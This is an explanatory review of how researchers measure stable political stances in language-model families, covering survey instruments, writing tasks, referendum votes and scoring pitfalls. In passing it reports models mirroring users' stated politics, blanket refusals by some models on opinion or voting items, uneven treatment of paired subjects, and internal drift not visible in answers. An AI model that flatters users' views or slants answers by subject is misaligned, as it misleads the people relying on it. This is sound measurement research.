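# Stable opinion signatures that distinguish one AI model family from another

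## What an opinion signature is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. People ask them political questions, and on some disputed ones the answer depends on which company's model they use. Ahead of the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write essays, blog posts and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals, such as introducing a third legal gender, and looked at which side the texts took (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). The models from Anthropic (Claude), DeepSeek, Google (Gemini) and Mistral had similar profiles. OpenAI's ChatGPT more often produced neutral or ambivalent text, and Elon Musk's Grok differed most from the rest, on topics such as migration, crime and gender.

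An opinion signature is a pattern of stances that recurs within one model family and differs from the patterns of other families. A stance is the side an answer takes, which may be for, against, balanced or none. A model family is the line of models that one developer releases under one name, in successive versions and different sizes. To count as a signature, the pattern must persist when someone repeats the question, rewords it or asks the developer's next model in that family.

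The Swedish study used one version per family, so it provides much more evidence about difference than about recurrence. Grok's record shows why recurrence needs its own check. Among the major models released by late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok the most left-wing on contentious political questions, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers who ran the ratings. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer release had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, a clear move in a conservative direction. But the two studies used different instruments, which could account for some of the difference between their results. An instrument is whatever researchers use to draw out and score stances, whether a questionnaire (such as OpinionQA,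 which uses questions from US opinion polls), a writing task like the Swedish one, or a practical decision.

### Shared lean, style and belief

Nearly all language models have some political tendencies in common. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 people in the US rated the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. A slant that most models share doesn't help a reader work out which model is answering.

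A family can share a lean with other families and still have a signature, because a signature depends on how much the family differs from the others. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, an article for The Washington Post, reported that even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. This is compatible with the Swedish result, since a family can be left of centre overall and still differ sharply from the others on gender or crime.

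An opinion signature is based on the side a model takes, so it should remain if an editor completely rewrites the answer but keeps its meaning. Writing style can also identify a model, even when the text expresses no opinion. For example, vocabulary, sentence length or frequent bullet points may show which model wrote a recipe.

A stance is something we observe in a model's output, and it doesn't show that the model holds a belief. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review the use of psychological tests on language models in *Large language model psychometrics*. They treat the tests as measuring systematic patterns in responses and make no claim about an underlying mental state. Bruinsma and colleagues caution that safety policies, system instructions and the choice of training data can all produce a pattern that looks like an ideology. Timoneda explains that training on people's preferences also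 teaches models to go along with whatever views a user has stated, so a stance may only echo the person asking.

A model can change internally without its answers changing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained a small Qwen model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Readings of the model's internal state moved steadily as that share grew, but its answers did not change until the share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the answers closely tracked the internal readings. The test questions concerned traits such as self-interest, not politics. Still, if one setting can determine whether an internal change reaches the answers, the stance a model expresses is weak evidence of its internal state.

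### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers build an assistant in stages, and model families can diverge at any of them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's software adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model so that it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of books, articles and websites. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In Timoneda's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France continues with another question, about the capital of Germany.

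Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on prompts paired with good answers, and as few as 1,000 pairs can teach a model to follow instructions it has never seen. In one common method, the model then writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that ranks high. Someone has to decide what a good answer about abortion looks like and whether the model should give one at all, so post-training involves political judgement even if the developer only wanted a helpful product.

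Each new version goes through some or all of this again. Version names do not always show what changed because, as Kaplan points out, providers also update models without renaming them. A company can also have more than one model family. Google releases both Gemini and a separate line called Gemma, and the two may not behave alike.

The public rarely uses a model without additions. An operator, the company that runs the service, can place a system prompt before the user's message. This prompt contains standing instructions, often invisible to the user, on matters such as how to handle politics. A consumer app may also add classifiers that block some requests, filters that alter answers, and a memory of earlier chats. Many researchers use the developer interface, which lets their software send prompts to the model without most of these additions. Results from the app may not hold for the developer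 interface, or the reverse. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that only two of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice openly backed a candidate. Such endorsements were rare whether the app's memory feature was on or off, but memory changed how the answers were structured, which a test without the feature could not have detected.

Chance also affects a model's answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the picks are. Always taking the most probable token would produce the same text each time, but assistants do not normally run that way. A single answer is therefore only one of many the model could have given. If a model favours some policy in seven answers out of ten, about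 three in ten people who ask it once will get an answer that does not favour it.

### Dividing up the variation

Suppose a researcher has collected stance scores on one question from several families, with several versions of each, several wordings and several runs. The scores will vary for all of these reasons at once. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a convenient measure because the researcher can split it into parts that add up:

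total variance = variance between families + variance between versions of a family + variance between wordings + variance between repeated runs

A signature is strong when the family term is large compared with the other three.

Published studies already use parts of this approach. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) divides stance scores by policy statement, wording and repeated sampling. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) separates the randomness of a model's responses from its sensitivity to the prompt. It divides that sensitivity into the effects of language, phrasing and answer format, plus a remainder that these don't explain. Neither study includes a term for model family, so a study of signatures has to add one.

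This invented example has two families, two wordings of one question and two runs of each. Scores range from −1 (against) to +1 (for).

| Invented scores | Wording 1, run 1 | Wording 1, run 2 | Wording 2, run 1 | Wording 2, run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Family B | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The average of all eight scores is 0.1. Each family's average is 0.4 from that, so the family term is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. Within a family, each wording's average is 0.2 from the family's average, so the wording term is 0.04. Each run is 0.1 from its wording's average, so the run term is 0.01. The total is 0.21, and the family term is about 76% of it.

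If every score in Family B rises by 0.6, that family's average becomes 0.3, the family term drops to 0.01, and the family share falls to about 17%. Both families now favour the policy, and a reader who saw a single score would struggle to guess which family it came from. This shared lean appears in the overall average, which rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but not in the variance.

The table has only one version per family, so it has no version term. We can return to the original scores and suppose that the next version of Family A averages −0.3 and the next version of Family B averages 0.5, with the same spread across wordings and runs. Each family then averages 0.1 over its two versions, so the family term is zero and the whole 0.16 moves to the version term. A researcher who tested only the first pair of models would have reported a strong signature that did not exist.

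In real data, two batches of answers from the same model rarely have identical averages. Kaplan handles this with a null test, which samples an unchanged model twice and measures how much the two samples differ by chance alone. Kaplan cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for how often early GPT models changed their answers when researchers repeated a question. A gap between families means little unless it clearly exceeds this noise.

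A single question is also weak evidence of a signature. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models occasionally switched between for and against on a motion when the researchers reworded the prompt, but the models' overall ideological patterns held across all the wordings. Those models are old now (GPT-3.5 was among them), but a pattern over many motions should still be steadier than any one vote. Averaging over all the questions, however, can hide differences between models. Bruinsma and colleagues found that no model clearly preferred one party, though the models differed a good deal on particular issues. Two families could have the same average and disagree on half the questions, so they have to be compared issue by issue.

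### When a model takes no side

A scale from "against" to "for" cannot record a refusal, in which the model declines to take or discuss a position. If researchers drop refusals from the data, they lose most of the answers from a family that usually refuses. If they score a refusal as zero, a model that will not discuss abortion gets the same score as one that sets out both sides.

Timoneda counts refusal as a separate outcome. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT engaged with every user and mirrored their views, while Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost no one else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six systems agreed with the user on whether pineapple belongs on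 pizza, so they were able to take sides, and their restraint on abortion is a matter of policy. An average score would miss most of these differences. It would also miss the change from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3, because Grok's average position stayed flat while its treatment of liberal users changed.

A habit of giving both sides can be as distinctive as a stance, but it too has to recur to count as a signature. In the Washington Post's test on hot-button issues, Gemini offered both left and right positions in more than 90% of its answers, while the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. But Bruinsma and colleagues found that ChatGPT supplied neutral or ambivalent text more often than other models did in Swedish writing assignments. In a third study, where the users' politics were known, GPT agreed with whoever was asking. The tasks were very different and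 the model versions may have differed too, so it is not clear that GPT has a consistent habit.

Some of the confusion comes from scoring. Timoneda treats an answer that takes no position as a refusal, whereas Bruinsma and colleagues keep balanced texts and refusals apart, so the same even-handed paragraph can count as a refusal in one study and a balanced answer in the other. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built from politicians' social media posts, has separate categories for answers that cite too little context to judge, avoid taking a stance, or address a side issue.

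If a family passes both tests on some set of questions, the next questions are how well the pattern persists across languages, users and versions, and whether it comes from the text the model learned from, the post-training or the operator's instructions. Another is whether it amounts to an editorial stance, a consistent direction on disputed matters that results from a publisher's choices, as at a newspaper. This last question is hard to settle from outside because developers disclose only part of the process, Timoneda notes, so an observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

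## Scoring a model's answers to opinion surveys

To compare model families, researchers first turn answers into numbers, most often by giving the models questionnaires written for people. Most of these use forced choice, where the prompt lists the possible answers and the model has to pick one. This can give a different result from letting the model write freely. Poll questions are especially useful because thousands of people have already answered them, so researchers can compare the model's answers with theirs.

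### OpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had put these questions to its American Trends Panel in 15 polls between 2017 and 2021. The panel has about 10,000 members, whom Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. The topics include guns, race, privacy and trust in science. Scoring a model takes four steps:

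1. The researcher gives the model a question with its options labelled A, B, C and so on. The prompt stops at the point where the answer should come.
2. Instead of letting the model write, software reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. It ignores all other tokens, sets aside the option to refuse, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. For the human side, the researcher takes the share of respondents who chose each option. This can be the whole US sample or one of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.
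4. A formula compares the two distributions, and the researcher averages the result over all the questions.

The formula uses the Wasserstein distance, W. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the numbered options, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving the whole pile by one option counts as 1 unit of work. Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that takes into account the order of the options. If everyone answered "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the public than one that always answers "not at all", but many standard measures would score the two models the same.

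similarity = 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of ordered options, and N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A similarity of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose people split 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 over four options, and the model's probabilities are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. W is the sum of the gaps between their running totals. After the first, second and third options, the people's totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model's are 0, 0 and 0.1. The gaps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so W = 1.4. The similarity is 1 − 1.4/3, or 0.53.

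This score compares a model only with people. A second model with the mirror-image answer (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) would also score 0.53 against these people, even though its similarity to the first model is only 0.07. Researchers looking for opinion signatures should therefore also apply the formula to pairs of models.

The 2023 results are now out of date. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and each of the 60 demographic groups resembled the US public more closely than any of the models did. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. The OpenAI models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, though they matched conservatives best on some topics, such as religion.

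Models trained with human feedback also gave less varied answers. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no real group of Democrats would. As a result, its similarity to Democrats was 0.72, lower than the 0.78 of the base model davinci. But the gap between its Democratic and Republican scores was about three times as large (0.039 against 0.012). So text-davinci-003 leaned further towards Democrats while resembling them less, and either measure alone would be misleading.

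### What breaks a poll-based score

A model can score well without having any consistent position. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey and found that the models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to cancel out such biases, the base models' answers were split almost evenly on every question. As a result, groups whose answers are evenly split look best represented, regardless of the model's training data.

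The invented numbers from above show how this happens. The table adds a model that answers at random and a one-sided group whose answers are split 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

| Similarity | Divided group | One-sided group |
|---|---|---|
| Model that mostly picks the last option | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Model that answers at random | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The random model represents the divided group almost perfectly. Something similar may have happened in OpinionQA. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, the model most similar to the US public was ada, a base model with only 350 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

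The table also shows that a model's score depends heavily on the comparison group. The model that mostly picks the last option scores as very different from one group but nearly typical of the other.

I would not discard OpinionQA over this, because shuffling the options lowered all the scores slightly but left the ranking of the models, and the groups they were closest to, largely unchanged.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models varied their answers more from question to question, so the problem is worst for base models. As a precaution, researchers can ask every question with its answer options in several orders and average the results, which takes little compute.

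Closed models pose a different problem because the method needs probabilities that their developers may not reveal. In 2023 OpenAI's developer interface returned the 100 most probable tokens and AI21's returned 10. OpenAI later cut its number to five. If an option's letter is missing from the list, a researcher can only calculate an upper limit on its probability. Without a list, the researcher has to ask the question many times and count the answers, or use a single answer. In the example above, a model whose probabilities matched the public exactly would score 1, but a single answer from it would score 0.70 at best.

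Refusals are easy to miss in this format. On OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 assigned about 2% probability to refusing, close to the 1.5% of people who refused, even though developers were encouraging such models not to take sides on contentious issues. Software that reads only the listed letters also misses cases where the model was more likely to begin with a sentence about why it has no opinion.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 1,540 Pew questions more like Democrats or Republicans. They collected about one answer per question, model and condition. Each model was closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all the questions and on 75–82% of the 293 that divide the parties most, so the choice of questions changes the apparent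 size of the lean. The models' results are so similar that they look like a shared lean rather than a set of signatures. The lean reversed for all six models when the prompt said that a conservative Republican was asking.

### Comparing a model with whole countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

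Their score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country chooses the first of four options. A model that always chooses the second and a model that always chooses the fourth would both score 0, whereas the Wasserstein formula would give them 0.67 and 0. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

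This model also concentrated its answers. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Durmus and colleagues made the model's answers more similar to a country's by asking how someone from there would respond, but some of the new answers were caricatures. Answering as a Russian, the model gave a probability of 74% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold. A model can therefore match a country more closely on average and still represent it poorly on a given question.

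### The Political Compass

The Political Compass is an online test from 2001 that places people on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. It has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the totals give a position between −10 and +10 on each axis.

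The website does not publish its weights, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs them from 372 random sets of answers and the site's scores for them. In this reconstruction, 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one towards neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one.

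Ye and colleagues explain that psychological test scores usually get their meaning from a norm group, a representative sample of people whose results show what is typical. The compass has no norm group, so its zero isn't tied to the average voter in any country. A score of −3 on the economic axis means that a model's left-coded answers outweighed its right-coded ones, but we can't infer from it whether the model is to the left of most Americans or most Swedes.

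Random answers also average out to zero, so a score near the centre may mean that a model's answers did not depend on what the statements said. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, scored close to the centre, and half of its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as would be expected from guessing. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers did. A score near the centre is not a reliable sign of guessing, however, because a single random run would typically land about 2 points from zero on the economic axis.

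A tendency to agree distorts the scores more. On the economic axis, agreement counts as left for half the statements and as right for the other half, so a model that agreed with everything would score near zero. On the social axis, agreement counts in one direction for 31 statements and in the other for 12, so a model that gave the same extreme answer every time would land more than 4 points from the centre. Shuffling the options does not help, since a model that always agrees will choose "agree" wherever it appears. In one test, telling models to accept each statement's premise made them more willing to agree, even with a claim of racial superiority, and moved the social scores of all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end.

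The score can even change for reasons unrelated to politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that both prompt wording and further training shifted the results, and that training on politically neutral text, such as mathematical formulae, did not shift them differently from training on political text. This is a good reason to doubt that small differences in score reflect political positions.

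Researchers still use the compass mainly because it is short and makes large comparisons easy. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it on these grounds and also cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different tests. *POW* (2025) used it on 27 models from eight providers, but had them write a short essay about each statement, which reduces refusals. Törnberg and Schimmel also used it, but averaged the answers on a scale from −2 to +2 instead of copying the website's scoring. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored between −1.10 and −1.18, so the scores barely distinguished OpenAI's models from Anthropic's.

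### Voting-advice questionnaires

Voting-advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, match voters with parties or candidates by comparing their answers to the same policy questions. These questionnaires have a clear advantage over the compass for scoring a model, because politicians have filled them in.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave Smartvote's 2023 questionnaire to 72 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. "Yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. The agreement between a model and a party is:

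agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" and a politician answers "yes", the difference is 25, its square is 625, and the agreement on that question is 93.75. If the politician answers "no", the squared difference is 5,625 and the agreement drops to 43.75. Squaring gives large disagreements much more weight than small ones, but each model's ranking of the parties hardly changed when Barmettler used plain differences instead.

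Missing answers are a bigger worry. Barmettler replaced them with the neutral value of 50, which is never more than 50 points from any politician's answer. By this formula, a blank questionnaire would show at least 75% agreement with every party. Barmettler therefore excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84% of the time. This and other checks left 66 of the 72 models.

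Barmettler also drew a political map using principal component analysis. This technique finds the combination of questions on which the politicians' answers vary most, then the next such combination that is unrelated to the first. These two combinations are the map's axes, and they captured about two thirds of the variation among the politicians. The first axis closely followed the usual order of the parties from left to right. Barmettler placed each model on the map by applying the same combinations to its answers. On this map, zero is the average position of the 184 politicians.

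By agreement score, the models were generally closest to the Social Democrats and the Greens, but on the map the average model was closest to two more centrist parties, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. The two methods can put different parties closest for the same answers because the map leaves out a third of the variation and the agreement formula gives lower scores to parties whose members disagree with one another. A map built from politicians' answers also has no axis for disagreements that politicians don't have, so two model families that differ only on such points would appear at the same position. Barmettler got a different result again from real referendum proposals, on which the models mostly agreed with centrist parties.

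Voting-advice tools are also short. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* reports that they usually have 20 to 65 statements, chosen by experts, and uses thousands of parliamentary motions instead. With so few statements, the experts' choices determine which differences between model families a tool can reveal.

### Moving away from party scores and questionnaires

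*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checks models' answers against the values of the German constitution, which do not belong to any one party. This standard differs from the Political Compass, which the paper describes as a common approach, and the Wahl-O-Mat, which it notes researchers use in a similar way.

In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measure models' perplexity on manifestos and parliamentary speeches instead of asking survey questions. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. Because the model answers no questions, the results can't be affected by refusals, a tendency to agree, or the order of answer options. The method also works on base models, whose survey answers depend too heavily on the wording of the prompt to be useful. Across ten models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama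 families, the texts of social democratic parties were generally more predictable than those of nationalist and far-right parties.

Perplexity does not measure stance, because a model can predict a speech well without taking the speaker's side. Calculating it requires access to token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide, and raw values are not comparable between families that divide text into tokens differently. Lerner and Yvon could still compare how each model's perplexity scores ranked the parties, and the rankings were similar in all three families.

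## Measuring positions in written answers and concrete decisions

People ask chatbots to draft a blog post, explain a war or help them decide how to vote, but few give them a multiple-choice survey. A questionnaire score is therefore useful mainly if it predicts what a model writes or decides in such cases, and it often fails to predict this.

### When models can answer freely

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, ran an early test of ten models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass. Of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed, 10 had used prompts that forced the model to choose. When Röttger and colleagues listed the options without insisting on a choice, three of the four GPT versions never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant of the ten models gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers,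 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice often made these models state a position they would not otherwise have taken.

The researchers then told GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to take a clear side on the same statements in blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts. On about a third of the statements, each model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement showed the reverse pattern. The difference seems more likely to reflect a habit of agreeing with listed options, a habit of disagreeing in essays, or both, than a change of politics. It still moved the scores, mostly towards the right on the economic axis and towards the libertarian end on the social one.

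Both models are long obsolete, but the format still matters. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested newer open models and found that a model's compass position could change when it wrote an intermediate answer before choosing an option.

Questionnaires on other subjects have the same weakness. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. None of the tests predicted behaviour in the matching task. Models that scored as less sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the corresponding tasks.

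Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They found that two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between a questionnaire and the model's likely replies to real user queries was only about 0.3. Questionnaire items make it fairly obvious what they test, and the models' answers became less consistent when the researchers disguised this. In people, questionnaire results did help predict which of the replies they identified with.

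The average also hides large differences within one family. On one questionnaire, the correlation was 0.72 for a large Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for a Qwen 3 model. A questionnaire that is a fair guide to one model may therefore be useless for another in the same family.

### Scoring ordinary writing requests

Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring the texts themselves. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, took 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots. They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Combining the templates with these wordings gives about 2.5 million prompts. They used roughly a quarter of them, and each model answered each of those five times.

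Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rated each text from 1 (only favourable) to 5 (only critical), with a separate label for refusals. When its ratings were checked against 500 human ratings, it almost never confused support with opposition. Most of its mistakes were in choosing between "only" and "mostly" favourable or critical.

The neutral wording measures a model's default stance, the position it takes when nobody asks for one. Röttger and colleagues counted a default stance if at least half of a model's texts on an issue fell into the same category, including neutral. All eight models had a default stance on more than 70% of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini leaned clearly for or against on 111 issues. It wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language, for example, but stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

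The positive and negative wordings test whether a model will write what the user wants. GPT-4o-mini consistently produced favourable texts on request for 167 issues and critical ones for 197, though it often mentioned the other side too. The model was harder to steer away from its default stance on issues where that stance was stronger.

The four families tested (GPT, Llama, Qwen and OLMo) behaved very similarly. The researchers compared pairs of models using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the square of the distance used for GlobalOpinionQA. Averaged over all issues, the divergence was below 0.01 within a family and at most 0.02 between families.

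These numbers slightly understate how much the models differ, because the divergence grows slowly while the differences are small. Suppose one model writes favourably about an issue 58% of the time and a second does so 42% of the time, and both are neutral otherwise. Their divergence is only 0.02, but a reader could notice the difference after a few dozen texts.

The clearest exception was China. Qwen was often neutral about internet restrictions there and mostly positive about the country's political system, while the other families were critical of the restrictions and more negative about the system. The test dates from November 2024 and did not include Claude, Gemini or Grok. Bruinsma and colleagues included all three in their 2026 Swedish writing tasks and found clearer differences.

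### Templates that lean

The phrase that fills the slot in a prompt template has to fit every template, and a phrase that fits grammatically may not be neutral. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested how much this matters on six topics: immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI, and three wars. One set of 2,700 prompts came from templates, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote another 2,700 using real user prompts as examples. Both sets included requests for information, requests for the model's opinion, and writing tasks, each either neutral or slanted to one side.

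Chalkidis sent both sets to GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. Three other models rated the answers from −2 (entirely on one side) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (entirely on the other), and the majority rating counted.

| Average distance from neutral, neutral requests only | Templates | Prompts written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Most of GPT's apparent lean on neutral requests therefore came from the prompts. The largest gaps were on climate change and Ukraine, where the slot contained phrases like "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". When GPT answered requests for information about climate change, it leaned towards urgency by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with Claude's prompts.

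The smaller figures are probably closer to what users see. When people ranked three prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them, they placed Claude's about as high as genuine ones and the templates clearly lower. But a single model wrote the whole second set, so the result depends partly on how that model writes neutral questions. Chalkidis also did not check the answer ratings against human ratings.

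Asking a model for a slanted text mostly measures how closely it follows the request. With Claude's prompts, GPT's texts on immigration averaged −1.82 when the user wanted a favourable text and +0.85 when the user wanted a critical one. When users with the same slants only asked for information, the averages were −0.78 and −0.04.

Even so, which requests a model will carry out can distinguish it from others. Grok complied more readily than the other model with requests for texts that played down climate change or defended the US and Israeli strikes on Iran. This was true with both sets of prompts, although the choice of prompts changed how far each model seemed to lean.

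### From a questionnaire to a vote

*PoliticsBench* (2026) uses role-play to test what a model does when it has to commit to a position, which essays don't show. Each of its 20 scenarios, on topics such as forming a union at work, has four stages that put growing pressure on the model to take a side. Other models then rate the answers on which political values they express and how firmly they commit to a position.

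The 66 models in the Smartvote comparison answered 67 of the questionnaire's 75 questions, because the other eight, about dividing up a budget, did not suit the method. Barmettler then tested nine leading models on real decisions by asking them to vote on 48 Swiss federal referendum proposals from March 2021 to March 2026. In the main test, each model read the government's short summary in German and answered yes or no. Some models voted differently in other languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models in the comparison. When given the full official booklet, it refused only 13% of the time, so it had no fixed rule against voting.

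Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and calculated how each model's agreement with a party correlated with the party's rank. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means it rises with every step. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, and all eight models had a higher correlation on the referendums. The positive average does not mean the models are right-wing, because five of the eight agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte. Claude was closest to the Green Liberals on both Smartvote and the referendums.

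A model's survey position also did not predict whether its votes were closer to the left or the right. The correlation was −0.25, with a p-value of 0.55, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than half the time. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight models, a correlation would have to be about 0.74 or stronger to be statistically significant. The models' survey positions were also very close together, which left little variation from which to predict their votes.

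The families differed most clearly in how often they voted yes, which had little to do with left and right. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, while the other models' yes rates did not differ significantly from half. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where it was the conservative answer. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Barmettler concludes that these two models are averse to change.

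Barmettler also suggests that this kind of caution explains the overall shift, since left-wing parties recommend change more often and a model that rejects change will agree with them less. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well but is less convincing for GPT and Claude, which approved about half of the proposals and still moved away from the left.

Other explanations are possible. Smartvote has four answer options and a referendum has two, which lowers agreement in general. Barmettler argues that this cannot reverse the order of the parties, but accepts that the effect of the scale is hard to separate from a real change in behaviour. The two instruments also cover different proposals. One Smartvote question, on a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, is as concrete as many referendum proposals, although Barmettler calls Smartvote abstract. A better test would present the same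 proposals in both formats.

The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters 97.9% of the time. Memorization could determine which party a model agrees with, although Barmettler argues that it would not. A model that had memorized the results would agree most with the parties that usually win, and it would look centrist if those parties are in the centre. Agreement with the public was not significantly lower on votes held after the models' release, but for two of the models there were only eight such votes.

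### Paired requests

A model can avoid taking sides and still treat the two sides differently. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, test for this with 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. They send the same request about both, for example to argue that the subject is good or to say how bad it is. In one case, GPT-5.5 gave two answers that would not look especially suspicious separately. It declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead, but it wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity when given the same request.

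The researchers calculate two scores from 1,000 such pairs of answers:

- **Sentiment consistency** compares tone and framing. A judging model reads both answers together and looks for differences such as extra caveats or stricter demands for evidence on one side. A score of 100% means that it found none.
- **Helpfulness consistency** shows how fully the model did what the user asked. The judge rates each answer separately, and the score is the average.

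Using both scores helps identify models that only look fair. A model that hedges everything has a consistent tone but helps nobody, while one that argues whatever position it is given is helpful but gives one-sided answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3% for tone and 64.3% for helpfulness. When Phan and colleagues added the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its app, the model's tone score rose to 50.8% and its helpfulness score fell to 52.4%.

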